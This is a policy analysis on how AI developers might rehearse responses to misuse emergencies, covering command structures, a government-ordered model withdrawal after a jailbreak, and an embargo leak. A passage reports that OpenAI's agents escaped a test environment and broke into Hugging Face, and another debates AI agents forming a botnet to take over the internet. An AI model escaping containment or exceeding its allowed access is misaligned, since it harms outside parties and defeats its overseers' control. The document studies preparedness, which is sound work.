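The drills went through OpenAI's standard decision process, in which the advisory group recommends, the company's leadership decides, and the board can overrule it. So the executives whose commercial instincts a drill was meant to test could decide not to hold it.

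OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its obligations under the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Its section on critical safety incidents describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause and the extent of the harm, and contain it if necessary. The company also works out whether it must report the incident, and gathers the information in time for the legal deadline.

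The section doesn't mention practising any of this. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside the newer document and says the two together describe its practices, so an omission from one doesn't mean that the drills have ended. The newer document's arrangement for learning from real incidents is weak. It says OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so the people who handled an incident badly could decide that it needs no review. FEMA's method, by contrast, calls for a review after every exercise.

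OpenAI has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, so a tabletop exercise lasting an afternoon could also test how the company's plans work together. The AI safety plan presumably applies if a gang uses the model to attack a hospital, and the cybersecurity plan if someone breaks into OpenAI's servers. But both plans could apply if the gang broke into the account of an approved security firm and used the firm's wider access to the model to attack the hospital. The two teams might then start work without telling each other, or each might assume that the other was handling it.

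### What the companies told a survey

Company policies describe only what developers intend to do. The best source on what they have done is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked developers which parts of an emergency response they had in place. The options included "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months", a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock rota, and 24-hour contacts in government.

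| Developer | Live drill in the past 12 months | What else it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Every other capability on the list |
| OpenAI | Mentioned none | Response plans, escalation thresholds, staff on call, and one real rollback |
| Anthropic | Mentioned none | Referred to its scaling policy, compliance framework and transparency pages |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | No answer shown | Nothing shown for this question, though both returned the survey |
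| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | Did not return the survey | |

The index doesn't cover Microsoft. Google DeepMind or Meta may well hold exercises that they chose not to describe, so a blank in the table doesn't mean that a developer holds none.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "yes", and it is hard to know how much preparation that answer reflects. The option reads "drill/simulation", which some companies may take to include a discussion around a table, and Z.ai gave no date or scenario. Z.ai had also answered yes in the previous edition, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but the two 12-month periods probably overlap, so a single drill in the summer of 2025 could account for both answers. Z.ai is also among the companies that have published no safety framework, so outsiders have no written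 plan to compare the drill with.

OpenAI instead cited a real use of its rollback mechanism. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, because the new version flattered users too much. Real use is better evidence than any drill that the mechanism works. It is weaker evidence about a misuse emergency, because no attacker was looking for a way around the change and customers went back to a version they had been using days earlier. OpenAI gave the same example in both editions of the survey. By the second edition, the rollback was just over a year old and a newer model had replaced GPT-4o.

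The survey made it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to give a partial yes. To tick the box for rollback, for example, a company had to have both maintained the capability and tested it within the year, including on models it used internally. A careful lawyer might prefer "Other" if the company met only most of these conditions. But "Other" came with space to write in, and either company could have used it to report any tabletop exercise it had held.

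Developers have also taken part in exercises that CISA organised. These are better documented than any exercises the companies have run themselves.

### Planning for the day after

The most direct public confirmation that OpenAI holds exercises came in an October 2026 Axios story, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). The story mainly reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months.

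A spokesperson for OpenAI told Axios that the company runs preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and added that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. That wording suggests tabletop exercises. The statement doesn't cover when the exercises took place, who took part, whether any of them concerned misuse, or what OpenAI changed afterwards. Anthropic declined to comment, which a company might do whether or not it runs exercises.

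Most of the planning the story describes is political, so it is weak evidence that the companies are getting ready to respond. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly. They expect the economy's heavy dependence on building AI infrastructure, and the open-weight models people have already downloaded, to hinder that effort.

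A case in the same story shows how different the two kinds of preparation are. A hacker from China allegedly used AI tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The security firm CrowdStrike, which described the campaign, found that the hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the data.

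A company could be ready for the political questions that follow an incident without being ready to respond to it. Political planners at Anthropic would ask who will be blamed, which committee will summon the chief executive and what bill will follow. For a response exercise, the planners would start with an analyst who sees one odd request about selling a set of records. The exercise would test whether the analyst realises that the records are stolen and saves the logs. It would also test whether anyone at the company knows whom to call in Seoul, since the theft itself took place on other companies' models, whose logs Anthropic cannot see.

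Political planning is legitimate and overlaps somewhat with emergency exercises, since somebody has to brief ministers during an emergency and the June order showed how quickly a government can step in. Curi also mentions a bill, with support from both parties and some of the industry, that would require a kill switch on advanced AI. A developer that had timed a full withdrawal on a copy of its service could tell Congress something useful about that requirement. But the same few executives may have time for either political planning or an emergency exercise, and after an afternoon spent on Congress they may feel that they have prepared for the emergency.

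Some security professionals doubt that the most extreme scenario could happen. They mainly dispute a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a September 2026 essay that a swarm of AI agents might soon build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of taking over the entire internet. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched".

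Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the warning was not credible because Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police, according to Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026). In the same article, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne complained of "magical thinking". ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) describes him as a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that an attacker has no central switch to flip because the internet consists of many networks running different equipment and software.

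These objections concern the takeover of the whole internet, mostly by agents that have escaped their makers' control. They don't rule out a gang using a model to attack hospitals, and Guerrero-Saade himself thinks the recent hacks by AI agents deserve to be taken seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that a similar incident on a bigger scale could be a disaster even if it didn't reach the whole internet. In 2024, a security company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world with a single faulty update, according to ETV Bharat.

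The sceptics' questions are useful to exercise planners whether or not Amodei turns out to be right. To write the ground truth for an attack on the whole internet, planners would have to answer Martin's questions about how it would spread, last and evade the police. If they can't, the players will spend their time arguing about whether the scenario is possible. A scenario about one country's banks avoids that argument and still requires a developer to decide whether to restrict its model.

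### Whether to publish the results

Companies have good reasons to keep the results of an exercise private. Publishing them could show attackers where the company is weak, and players may be less candid if they expect their mistakes to become public.

A written record of an exercise could also hurt a developer in court. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google already face a growing number of wrongful-death claims over their chatbots. If Ostrand recorded in March that it couldn't restrict its model in time, and a gang attacked a hospital in April, the hospital's lawyers would want that record. In the worst case, Ostrand's own lawyers would advise it not to write an after-action report, and staff would have to rely on memory to fix the problems.

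Publicity could also make the exercises worse, because a company that has to announce whether it passed will be tempted to hold exercises it is sure to pass.

These are strong arguments against publishing a full after-action report. They have much less force against publishing the date of an exercise, its scope and the repairs that followed. The last of Ostrand's repairs is due on 30 April, so the company could publish a notice like this in May:

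*On 3 March we practised restricting our model during an attack on hospitals. Staff worked in real time on a copy of the service, and no outside organisation took part. We identified three repairs. We have completed and retested two, and the third is in progress.*

This notice would be of almost no use to an attacker, because it doesn't name the weak points and Ostrand has already fixed the worst of them. But a hospital could ask for the emergency number, a rival developer could offer to take part next time, and a regulator would know that a fuller report exists and could ask to see it. Next year's notice would show whether Ostrand had finished the third repair and whether it had held another exercise.

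The notice doesn't mention that Ostrand missed its time limit by 22 minutes. Readers lose useful information, but the omission is probably a sensible concession, because companies are much less tempted to choose easy exercises if they don't have to publish their times. Readers can also learn something similar from the number of repairs. A company that reports five exercises and no repairs is either extraordinarily well prepared or testing the wrong things. Companies could give the exact times to an outside reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential.

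Anthropic could include a paragraph about exercises in its Risk Reports without changing its current policy. Under that policy, it publishes a report every three to six months, which is supposed to be candid about its "state of preparedness" as well as the risks. The company may redact material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer also sees nearly all of it and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

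A company could still mislead readers of a short notice by calling an hour's discussion a simulation, as the survey's wording may have allowed. The notice should therefore state what kind of exercise it was, which systems staff operated and which outside organisations took part. Those details are harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, partly because the employees who are said to have taken part will read them.

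## Testing who is in command

Even with a good response plan, a developer can lose an hour because two people each think the other is supposed to give the order. OpenAI has separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, which could cause this confusion if an attack fell under both. An exercise can expose the confusion before it delays the response to a real attack. But the company must first write down who should decide, so that the evaluators have something to compare the players' behaviour with.

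### The Incident Command System

American fire services developed the Incident Command System, the usual method for assigning authority in an emergency, after the California wildfires of 1970. Crews from many agencies had fought those fires under separate chiefs and used different words for the same equipment. The system is now standard in the United States for all kinds of emergencies, and some technology companies use a version of it for outages.

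The first qualified responder becomes incident commander, sets the objectives and stays in charge until someone formally takes over. At a developer, this would often be the analyst on duty, for the few minutes before a trained commander comes online. Everyone else takes orders from one supervisor. A senior executive doesn't take command just by joining the call, which some executives find hard to accept.

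As the emergency grows, the commander delegates parts of the work. FEMA suggests that a supervisor direct about five people, because someone directing 15 will spend their time answering messages. The commander therefore appoints a head of operations, who directs the repairs, and if necessary a head of planning, who keeps track of the facts and prepares the next shift. Others can manage supplies and costs.

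A misuse emergency may last longer than one person can stay awake, so command has to change hands. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one on the situation, the objectives and any orders that staff haven't yet carried out. They agree on the minute at which command passes, and then tell everyone so that engineers don't keep calling the outgoing commander.

Some emergencies involve several organisations that each have their own authority, such as an oil spill that drifts out of a city's harbour into federal waters. The system handles these with unified command, in which each organisation sends one representative who can make decisions on its behalf. The representatives agree on a single set of objectives, and one head of operations carries them out. Each organisation keeps its legal powers, so nobody can overrule a member who refuses to agree. The arrangement also fails if the representatives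 have to check every decision with their headquarters.

### Giving each decision an owner

The table shows the system applied to an AI developer. The commander is a trained employee on a rota, who may be fairly junior in their normal job.

| Who | Job in the emergency | Decision to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Directs the response | Restricting or withdrawing the model, up to a stated limit |
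| Security team | Traces the attackers and saves the logs | When to ban an account and when to leave it open and watch |
| Safeguards team | Changes the filters and moves risky topics to a weaker model | Whether a new filter is ready for customers |
| Legal team | Advises the commander | Whether an outside demand binds the company |
| Communications team | Writes the public statements | The wording, once the commander has confirmed the facts |
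| Chief executive | Talks to ministers, the board and the largest customers | Going beyond the commander's limit; replacing the commander |
| Board | Approves the limits and later reviews how staff used them | Whether it can reverse a restriction, and whether the restriction stands while it confers |
| Cloud companies | Cut off or restore the model on their own platforms | Whose request they will act on, and how they verify it |

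Most of these decisions are easy to agree on before an emergency. The hard one is whether to restrict or withdraw a model that customers pay for, because the company loses revenue if it acts, while delay mostly harms people outside the company. If the plan leaves this decision to "leadership" without specifying who decides, executives will probably have to hold a conference call before anyone can act.

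It is better to name one commander and a deputy, and to state the limits of their authority. For example, the commander might be allowed to tighten any filter, cut off any customer not on the safety-critical list, and withdraw the whole model for two hours. After that, the chief executive would have to confirm the withdrawal or end it.

Anthropic's plans after the Fable 5 shutdown leave some doubt about who would be in command. In the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The proposal doesn't name the person who confirms the severity, and if a report arrives in the middle of the night, the rest of the response may have to wait for that person's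 decision.

### The arithmetic of approval

Requiring several people to approve a shutdown slows the response. Suppose that the commander, the chief executive and the chief lawyer must all agree, and that the company can reach each of them within 15 minutes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all three in that time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In nearly half of emergencies, the company's own rules would prevent it from acting within 15 minutes, even if everyone it reached agreed at once.

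If any one of the three may decide, the company fails to decide in time only when none of them answers. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so the chance that it can decide in time is about 0.99.

Delegation also leads to more wrongful shutdowns. Suppose that a person who hears about a false alarm wrongly orders a shutdown one time in ten, and that these errors are again independent. Each of the three people then has a 0.08 chance of both answering and wrongly ordering a shutdown.

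| Rule | Chance of deciding within 15 minutes | Chance that a false alarm causes a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Any two must agree | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Staff call down a fixed list, and the first to answer decides | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Any one of the three may order a shutdown, whatever the others think | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The last two rules are equally fast, but the last one causes more than twice as many wrongful shutdowns because any of three people can make the mistake on their own. This is a good argument for the Incident Command System's requirement that there be one commander at a time, with a known order of succession.

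Whether to let one person decide alone depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose a company has 20 false alarms for every real emergency, and everyone recognises the real ones. Moving from unanimity to any two of three then causes roughly one extra wrongful shutdown for each delay it prevents, while moving from two of three to the fixed list causes about 17. With these numbers, I would let one person tighten a filter but require two to withdraw the model.

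The table's results depend a good deal on the invented numbers and on the assumption that the three people are independent of one another. Listing three people hardly helps if they are all on the same flight to a conference. Similarly, if they are all looking at the same misleading dashboard, requiring them to agree protects customers much less than the table suggests.

Exercises can replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. The organisers can phone the people on the list at random hours and count how many answer, but they need to make many calls. If 16 calls out of 20 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94, so the chance of reaching all three could be below 0.2 or above 0.8. To learn about wrongful shutdowns, the organisers have to include false alarms. If a company rehearses only real emergencies, its commanders will learn that shutting down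 is always right.

Delegation can also be conditional. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized senior American commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. They could use this authority only when the situation was clearly too urgent to wait for a presidential decision. A developer has far less at stake and can reverse a mistake, so it can use a simpler condition, such as two unanswered calls in ten minutes. Without a condition like this, a nervous deputy will keep calling instead of taking command.

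### Disrupting the chain of command on purpose

The simplest way to test succession is to have the chief executive stop answering at an agreed moment, without the controllers telling anyone why. The evaluators record how long the team waits, who first points out that the commander can already decide, and whether the commander believes it. The chief executive should then return after 40 minutes and object to what the team has done. Under the Incident Command System, the commander remains in charge unless the chief executive formally takes over or appoints someone else. If half the team starts taking orders from the chief executive without a formal handover, the company effectively has two commanders.

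The controllers can test the same weakness at a lower level by arranging for conflicting orders to reach the same engineer within a few minutes. For example, the security team may want to leave a dozen accounts open for an hour to find out who is behind them, while the safeguards team wants to block them now. Both have good reasons. The engineer should take the conflict to the head of operations or the commander, who chooses and tells both teams. An engineer who just follows the latest order may happen to do the right thing, so the evaluators need to record how the choice was made as well as what it was.

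A cloud company can have good reasons to refuse a developer's request to cut off customers. An actor playing its duty manager might say that the company has its own contracts with these customers and won't cut them off because of a phone call from someone it doesn't know. The players then have to know who may make the request in writing, what the contract allows and whom to call next. The developer could also ask the real cloud company to take part, even if only to check that its duty staff recognise the developer's commander. If they don't, the two companies can fix this by exchanging names and a password.

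None of these tests works if the planners leave the difficult people out of the scenario. The US military made a similar mistake in an otherwise very productive exercise.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that tested how the US military planned for and handled crises. The exercise held from 9 to 13 June 1997 was the first large one about an attack on information systems, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified slides. In the order that activated its crisis team, the Joint Staff (1997) described it as a "no-notice" exercise. The heavily redacted briefing *Eligible Receiver 97-1* lists command relationships and dealings with other federal agencies among the objectives.

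Only the defenders were not told about the exercise in advance. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA) had spent about six months exploring the Defense Department's networks, with permission, and had left a harmless marker file everywhere it got in. John Campbell, the Air Force general who handled much of the follow-up, described these preparations in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012). The team could use only methods available to an outside attacker.

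The exercise's planners simulated attacks on power and telephone systems in American cities, including emergency lines, based on weaknesses that experts had assessed. The attacks on military networks were real. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes a scenario that also included a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking sites, in which North Korea, Iran and Cuba were trying to force a change in American policy.

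The NSA team broke into many military systems with commonly available hacking tools. Its targets included the National Military Command Center and the headquarters responsible for the Pacific, and its methods included changing or removing data and interrupting email. One of its leaders, Keith Abernethy, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that the team had done only about 30% of what it could have.

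The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that national decision-making was too slow for the attacks and that no structure existed to coordinate the military's defence. A Joint Staff memo of 9 June established the exercise's crisis team as a central point of coordination, but a team can coordinate without the authority to order another command to change its network. Campbell concluded that the military needed an operational commander who could direct the response.

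When about 30 people met to discuss the exercise, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, asked, "who's in charge?" Campbell could not remember whether he had raised his hand or someone had poked him. Another general at the meeting thought somebody had kicked his chair.

In *Observation Report*, Major General Byron of the Marine Corps notes that it was also hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country, and that this distinction determined whether the police or the military had jurisdiction. An AI developer will often face the same problem, because a burst of requests for attack code may come from a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a teenager. It should therefore decide in advance who will act before the source is known.

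Byron also complained that the exercise had given his policy and planning staff nothing to do. The list of events required no decisions from them, and when they tried to explain the wider implications, other players dismissed the point as irrelevant. Only eight of their officers took part. A developer could easily make the same mistake by giving every inject to its engineers, and it would then have no evidence of how well its lawyers would cope.

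In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, real intruders broke into military networks while the United States was preparing for possible operations in the Gulf. Officials at first couldn't rule out a hostile state, but the attackers were two 16-year-olds in California. According to an official history by JTF-GNO, a later military network command, once again no one took charge. The military hadn't yet fixed the problem that the exercise had exposed.

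The fix was a new task force with authority to defend the networks, which began work on 30 December 1998, more than 18 months after the exercise. Organizational disputes were a bigger obstacle than the technology. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) describes disagreements over the role of law enforcement and over which service would provide the leaders. The Navy also resisted a rule that would automatically give the task force authority over a unit's systems once the alert reached a certain level. A product team at an AI company might object to a commander's power over its model for much the same reason, since it would still have to run the service while somebody else gave the orders.

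Some of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. Campbell became the task force's first commander, and JTF-GNO was its successor. But the Joint Chiefs' slides and Byron's notes support their basic point, and the real attack makes it hard to dismiss the confusion as a product of the exercise.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 raised a harder problem because it took a decision away from the developer entirely. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei.

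The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

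The order came with some warning. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass that its researchers had found. Fortune (2026), citing sources familiar with Amazon, reported that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that he told the Treasury secretary the same day at their encouragement.

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the government spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. A source close to the company later denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

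If the Anthropic source is right about the call, the company had more than four hours in which it could have withdrawn the models voluntarily, offered a narrower restriction or asked to see the evidence. Once the letter arrived, it could only work out how to comply. A developer's plan should therefore name someone who can answer a government request before it becomes an order, and an exercise should include that stage.

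Anthropic also needed the cloud companies to carry out the shutdown. At 9:26pm, about four hours after the letter arrived, Amazon's cloud service announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a copy of the service's status page, preserves the notice. Amazon had found the bypass and alerted the government, and was now carrying out the shutdown on its own platform. This suggests that whoever plays the cloud company in an exercise should have interests of their own. Amazon cooperated, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a cloud company refuses.

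The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. S&P Global (2026) called this a partial reversal, but according to Lutnick's own words, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), neither model still requires a licence.

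In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

The government's legal authority remained doubtful throughout. It had treated access to a model over the internet as an export, but the Commerce Department had concluded in three earlier opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

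The legal argument may matter a great deal for the next order, but it was of little use to Anthropic on the evening of 12 June. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue afterwards. Its lawyers should be ready to advise on that choice within an hour, and it is reasonable to rehearse this.

Good contacts in government didn't prevent the order either. Anthropic had been working since late April with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. But the Commerce Department could act without other departments' formal agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter, and said companies now knew the government had "tools at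 our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release.

Unified command would have required the company and the government to agree on objectives. On 12 June they disagreed about whether there was an emergency, and the government had the power to act alone. Planners should assume that this can happen again. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request.

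An exercise based on the episode could begin with a phone call from an official who demands that the model be withdrawn within 90 minutes and won't explain why. The evaluators would record who takes the call, whether anyone verifies the caller's identity, and whether the person who answers has the authority to agree to anything. A few hours later, a written order would bar all foreign nationals, including employees.

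At that point the controllers should ask every foreign national on the response team to stop using the model. The real order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, and a developer may need some people who are not American to test a repair. If the commander is a foreign national, the exercise will also test whether the deputy is ready to take over.

The players should also ask what would end the restriction. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so the company had no stated condition to meet. If the commander gets the official to name a condition on the first evening, even a vague one, the engineers have something to work towards.

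## Testing what is told, to whom and when

The White House learned of the Fable 5 bypass during a phone call about something else, according to people familiar with Amazon. Whether or not that call led to the order, a developer would rather decide in advance which officials hear about a jailbreak, from whom and in what words. An information policy sets out these decisions for everyone the developer may have to tell. Almost any message that helps a defender can also help an attacker, alert a suspect, expose a customer's data or be used in a lawsuit.

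### Whom to tell first

Ostrand, the fictional developer in the hospital exercise, has to think about its staff, the hospital, the government, rival developers and the public, all within an hour or two of the first alert.

The developer's engineers need the list of suspicious accounts and the hospital's name. Everyone else at the company needs about two sentences, which should at least include the number to pass calls to. Support agents who hear nothing will tell worried customers that the service is normal. But if the company shares every detail with all staff, somebody will mention it to a friend at another company, and the whole staff will have seen the name of an innocent security firm on a list of suspected criminals.

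The hospital needs information it can use to find and stop the intruders. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) reports that network security firms see traffic to and from the attackers' servers, and firms that protect individual computers see the malicious files run, but neither can usually tell whether an AI model was involved. They rarely need to know during an intrusion, because their job is to detect and contain it. So "our model may have helped to write this" is much less useful to the hospital than the server address in the attack code and the time the gang asked for the code.

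Ostrand's lawyers may object to sending even that, because the message could look like an admission of fault and the logs behind it may contain other customers' private material. Both worries are reasonable, but Ostrand can deal with them before the emergency by agreeing on wording that covers what it has seen and what it doesn't yet know, and that includes no customer data beyond the technical traces.

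The police or a security agency can help in ways that no company can, such as by seizing a server. They may also ask Ostrand to leave the gang's accounts open so that investigators can watch them, while the hospital wants the accounts closed immediately. The official whom Ostrand tells may pass the news to another department, which may then order Ostrand to do something more drastic. Governments still depend heavily on what a developer chooses to tell them, so a nervous executive may wait when they shouldn't.

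A rival developer may be able to stop the gang from moving to its model, but it needs some description of the jailbreak, and a full description would show readers how to carry it out. Deciding what to tell the public is hardest. A public warning is worth the risk when it gives people something to do, such as disconnecting a device. If it only announces that criminals have found a jailbreak in Ostrand's model, it will frighten customers and prompt thousands of curious people to look for the jailbreak.

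A good way to choose the order is to ask what each recipient could do in the next hour only if told. In Ostrand's case, the hospital comes first, then the authorities, then the rival, and the public statement waits until there is advice to put in it. If the gang has already moved to the rival's model, the rival should move up the list. Evaluators can record the order of the players' calls and compare it with the order the players say they would have chosen.

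### Labels for sensitive messages

Once Ostrand has sent a message, it has to rely on the recipient not to pass it on. Security teams mark such messages with labels from the Traffic Light Protocol, which show how widely the recipient may share the contents. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may see the message | What Ostrand might send |
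|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The jailbreak itself, read out to a named engineer at a rival |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A list of suspicious accounts, for the cloud company's security team |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Traces of the attack, for a firm that runs several hospitals' networks |
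| GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels | A warning to hospital security teams that the gang is active |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice on Ostrand's public status page |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely has to ask. The labels are easy to learn and prevent some misunderstandings about what a recipient may do, but they have no legal force. They also cover only who may see a message, not when, so if Ostrand wants a partner to keep quiet until 14:00, it has to write that separately, with a time zone.

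Controllers can easily test whether players follow limits on sharing information. They can send a player an AMBER+STRICT message and then have an important customer ask what is going on. They can also send a sensitive message without a label and see whether the player asks before forwarding it.

### PHP2Shell: a secret that leaked

In October 2026, an emergency in ordinary software tested the same kind of arrangement on a very large scale. Researchers had found two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind a majority of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The security firm Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said advanced AI models had made it much easier to turn the old flaw into a working attack. The people who used AI to find the flaws reported them, so this wasn't a misuse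 emergency. But many organisations had to keep the flaws secret while they prepared the fix, and they failed to do so.

OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying problem on 11 August (ABC Color, *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores*, 2026). The PHP developers planned to publish the fix at 14:00 UTC on 22 October and gave it in advance to the organisations that package PHP for others, so that everyone could update at the same time. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later published a timeline of what went wrong (summarised in Mynavi News, *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱*, 2026).

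| Time (UTC) | What happened | What attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media, with a wrong release time and false severity scores | That something serious was coming |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project published a warning and moved the release forward by a day | The date and the severity |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally posted a video of its attack working, and copies survived after it deleted the original | That the attack worked, and some hints about how |
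| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security firm that had received the fix early, published software containing it | The fix itself, which they could compare with the old code |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project published the fix for everyone | The remaining details |

A label would have helped with only one of these three different failures. A self-employed consultant who posted the reference numbers later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant hadn't known about the embargo (an agreement to keep quiet until a set time). A contact had said there was none, having heard the same from somebody else. The information had thus passed through at least two people without its restriction, which a label in the text of the message might have preserved.

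Calif's video was an accident, so the remedy is to keep such a file away from anything that can publish it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the company's deliberate decision to publish the fix. He said that he had talked to several other researchers first, had told the group immediately afterwards, and had made the fix available to everyone, not only customers. The Foundation accused the company of breaking the embargo on its own and exposing users who were still waiting. The Foundation has the better argument about who bore the risk, because most of the people who relied on another supplier couldn't install anything for another six hours, though Lorenc could fairly argue that the secret was already leaking.

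The warning of 20 October is a good model for a developer with a secret to protect. According to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026), it gave the release time and the severity of the flaws, but not what the flaws were or which versions they affected. Administrators could still find their servers, work out who was responsible for updating them and book staff for the afternoon. The warning also said that the project would publish the fix sooner if the details became public or attacks began, so everyone knew what to watch for.

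The warning came four and a half hours after the first leak, and false details circulated in the meantime. A developer can write most of such a warning in advance, leaving blanks for the time and the severity, and an exercise can measure how long it takes to fill them in.

Organisations that couldn't update at once had to either stay exposed or take their systems offline, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged them to consider going offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among those that went offline. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice. An AI developer could make the same mistake by putting its emergency instructions on a help page that runs on the model it is about to withdraw. Players should discover this problem in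 an exercise, and the fix may be as simple as a mailing list with another provider.

It is hard to say how much harm the leaks did. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* reports that attempted attacks grew into the millions within hours of the release, and that Amazon's cloud service had seen attempts four days before the fix was due. That was at least two days before the reference numbers spread, so some attackers either had an earlier leak or had found the flaws themselves. About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls with management pages open to the internet. More came to light later. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point's security products, dating back to 30 October, in which intruders installed back doors and destructive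 tools.

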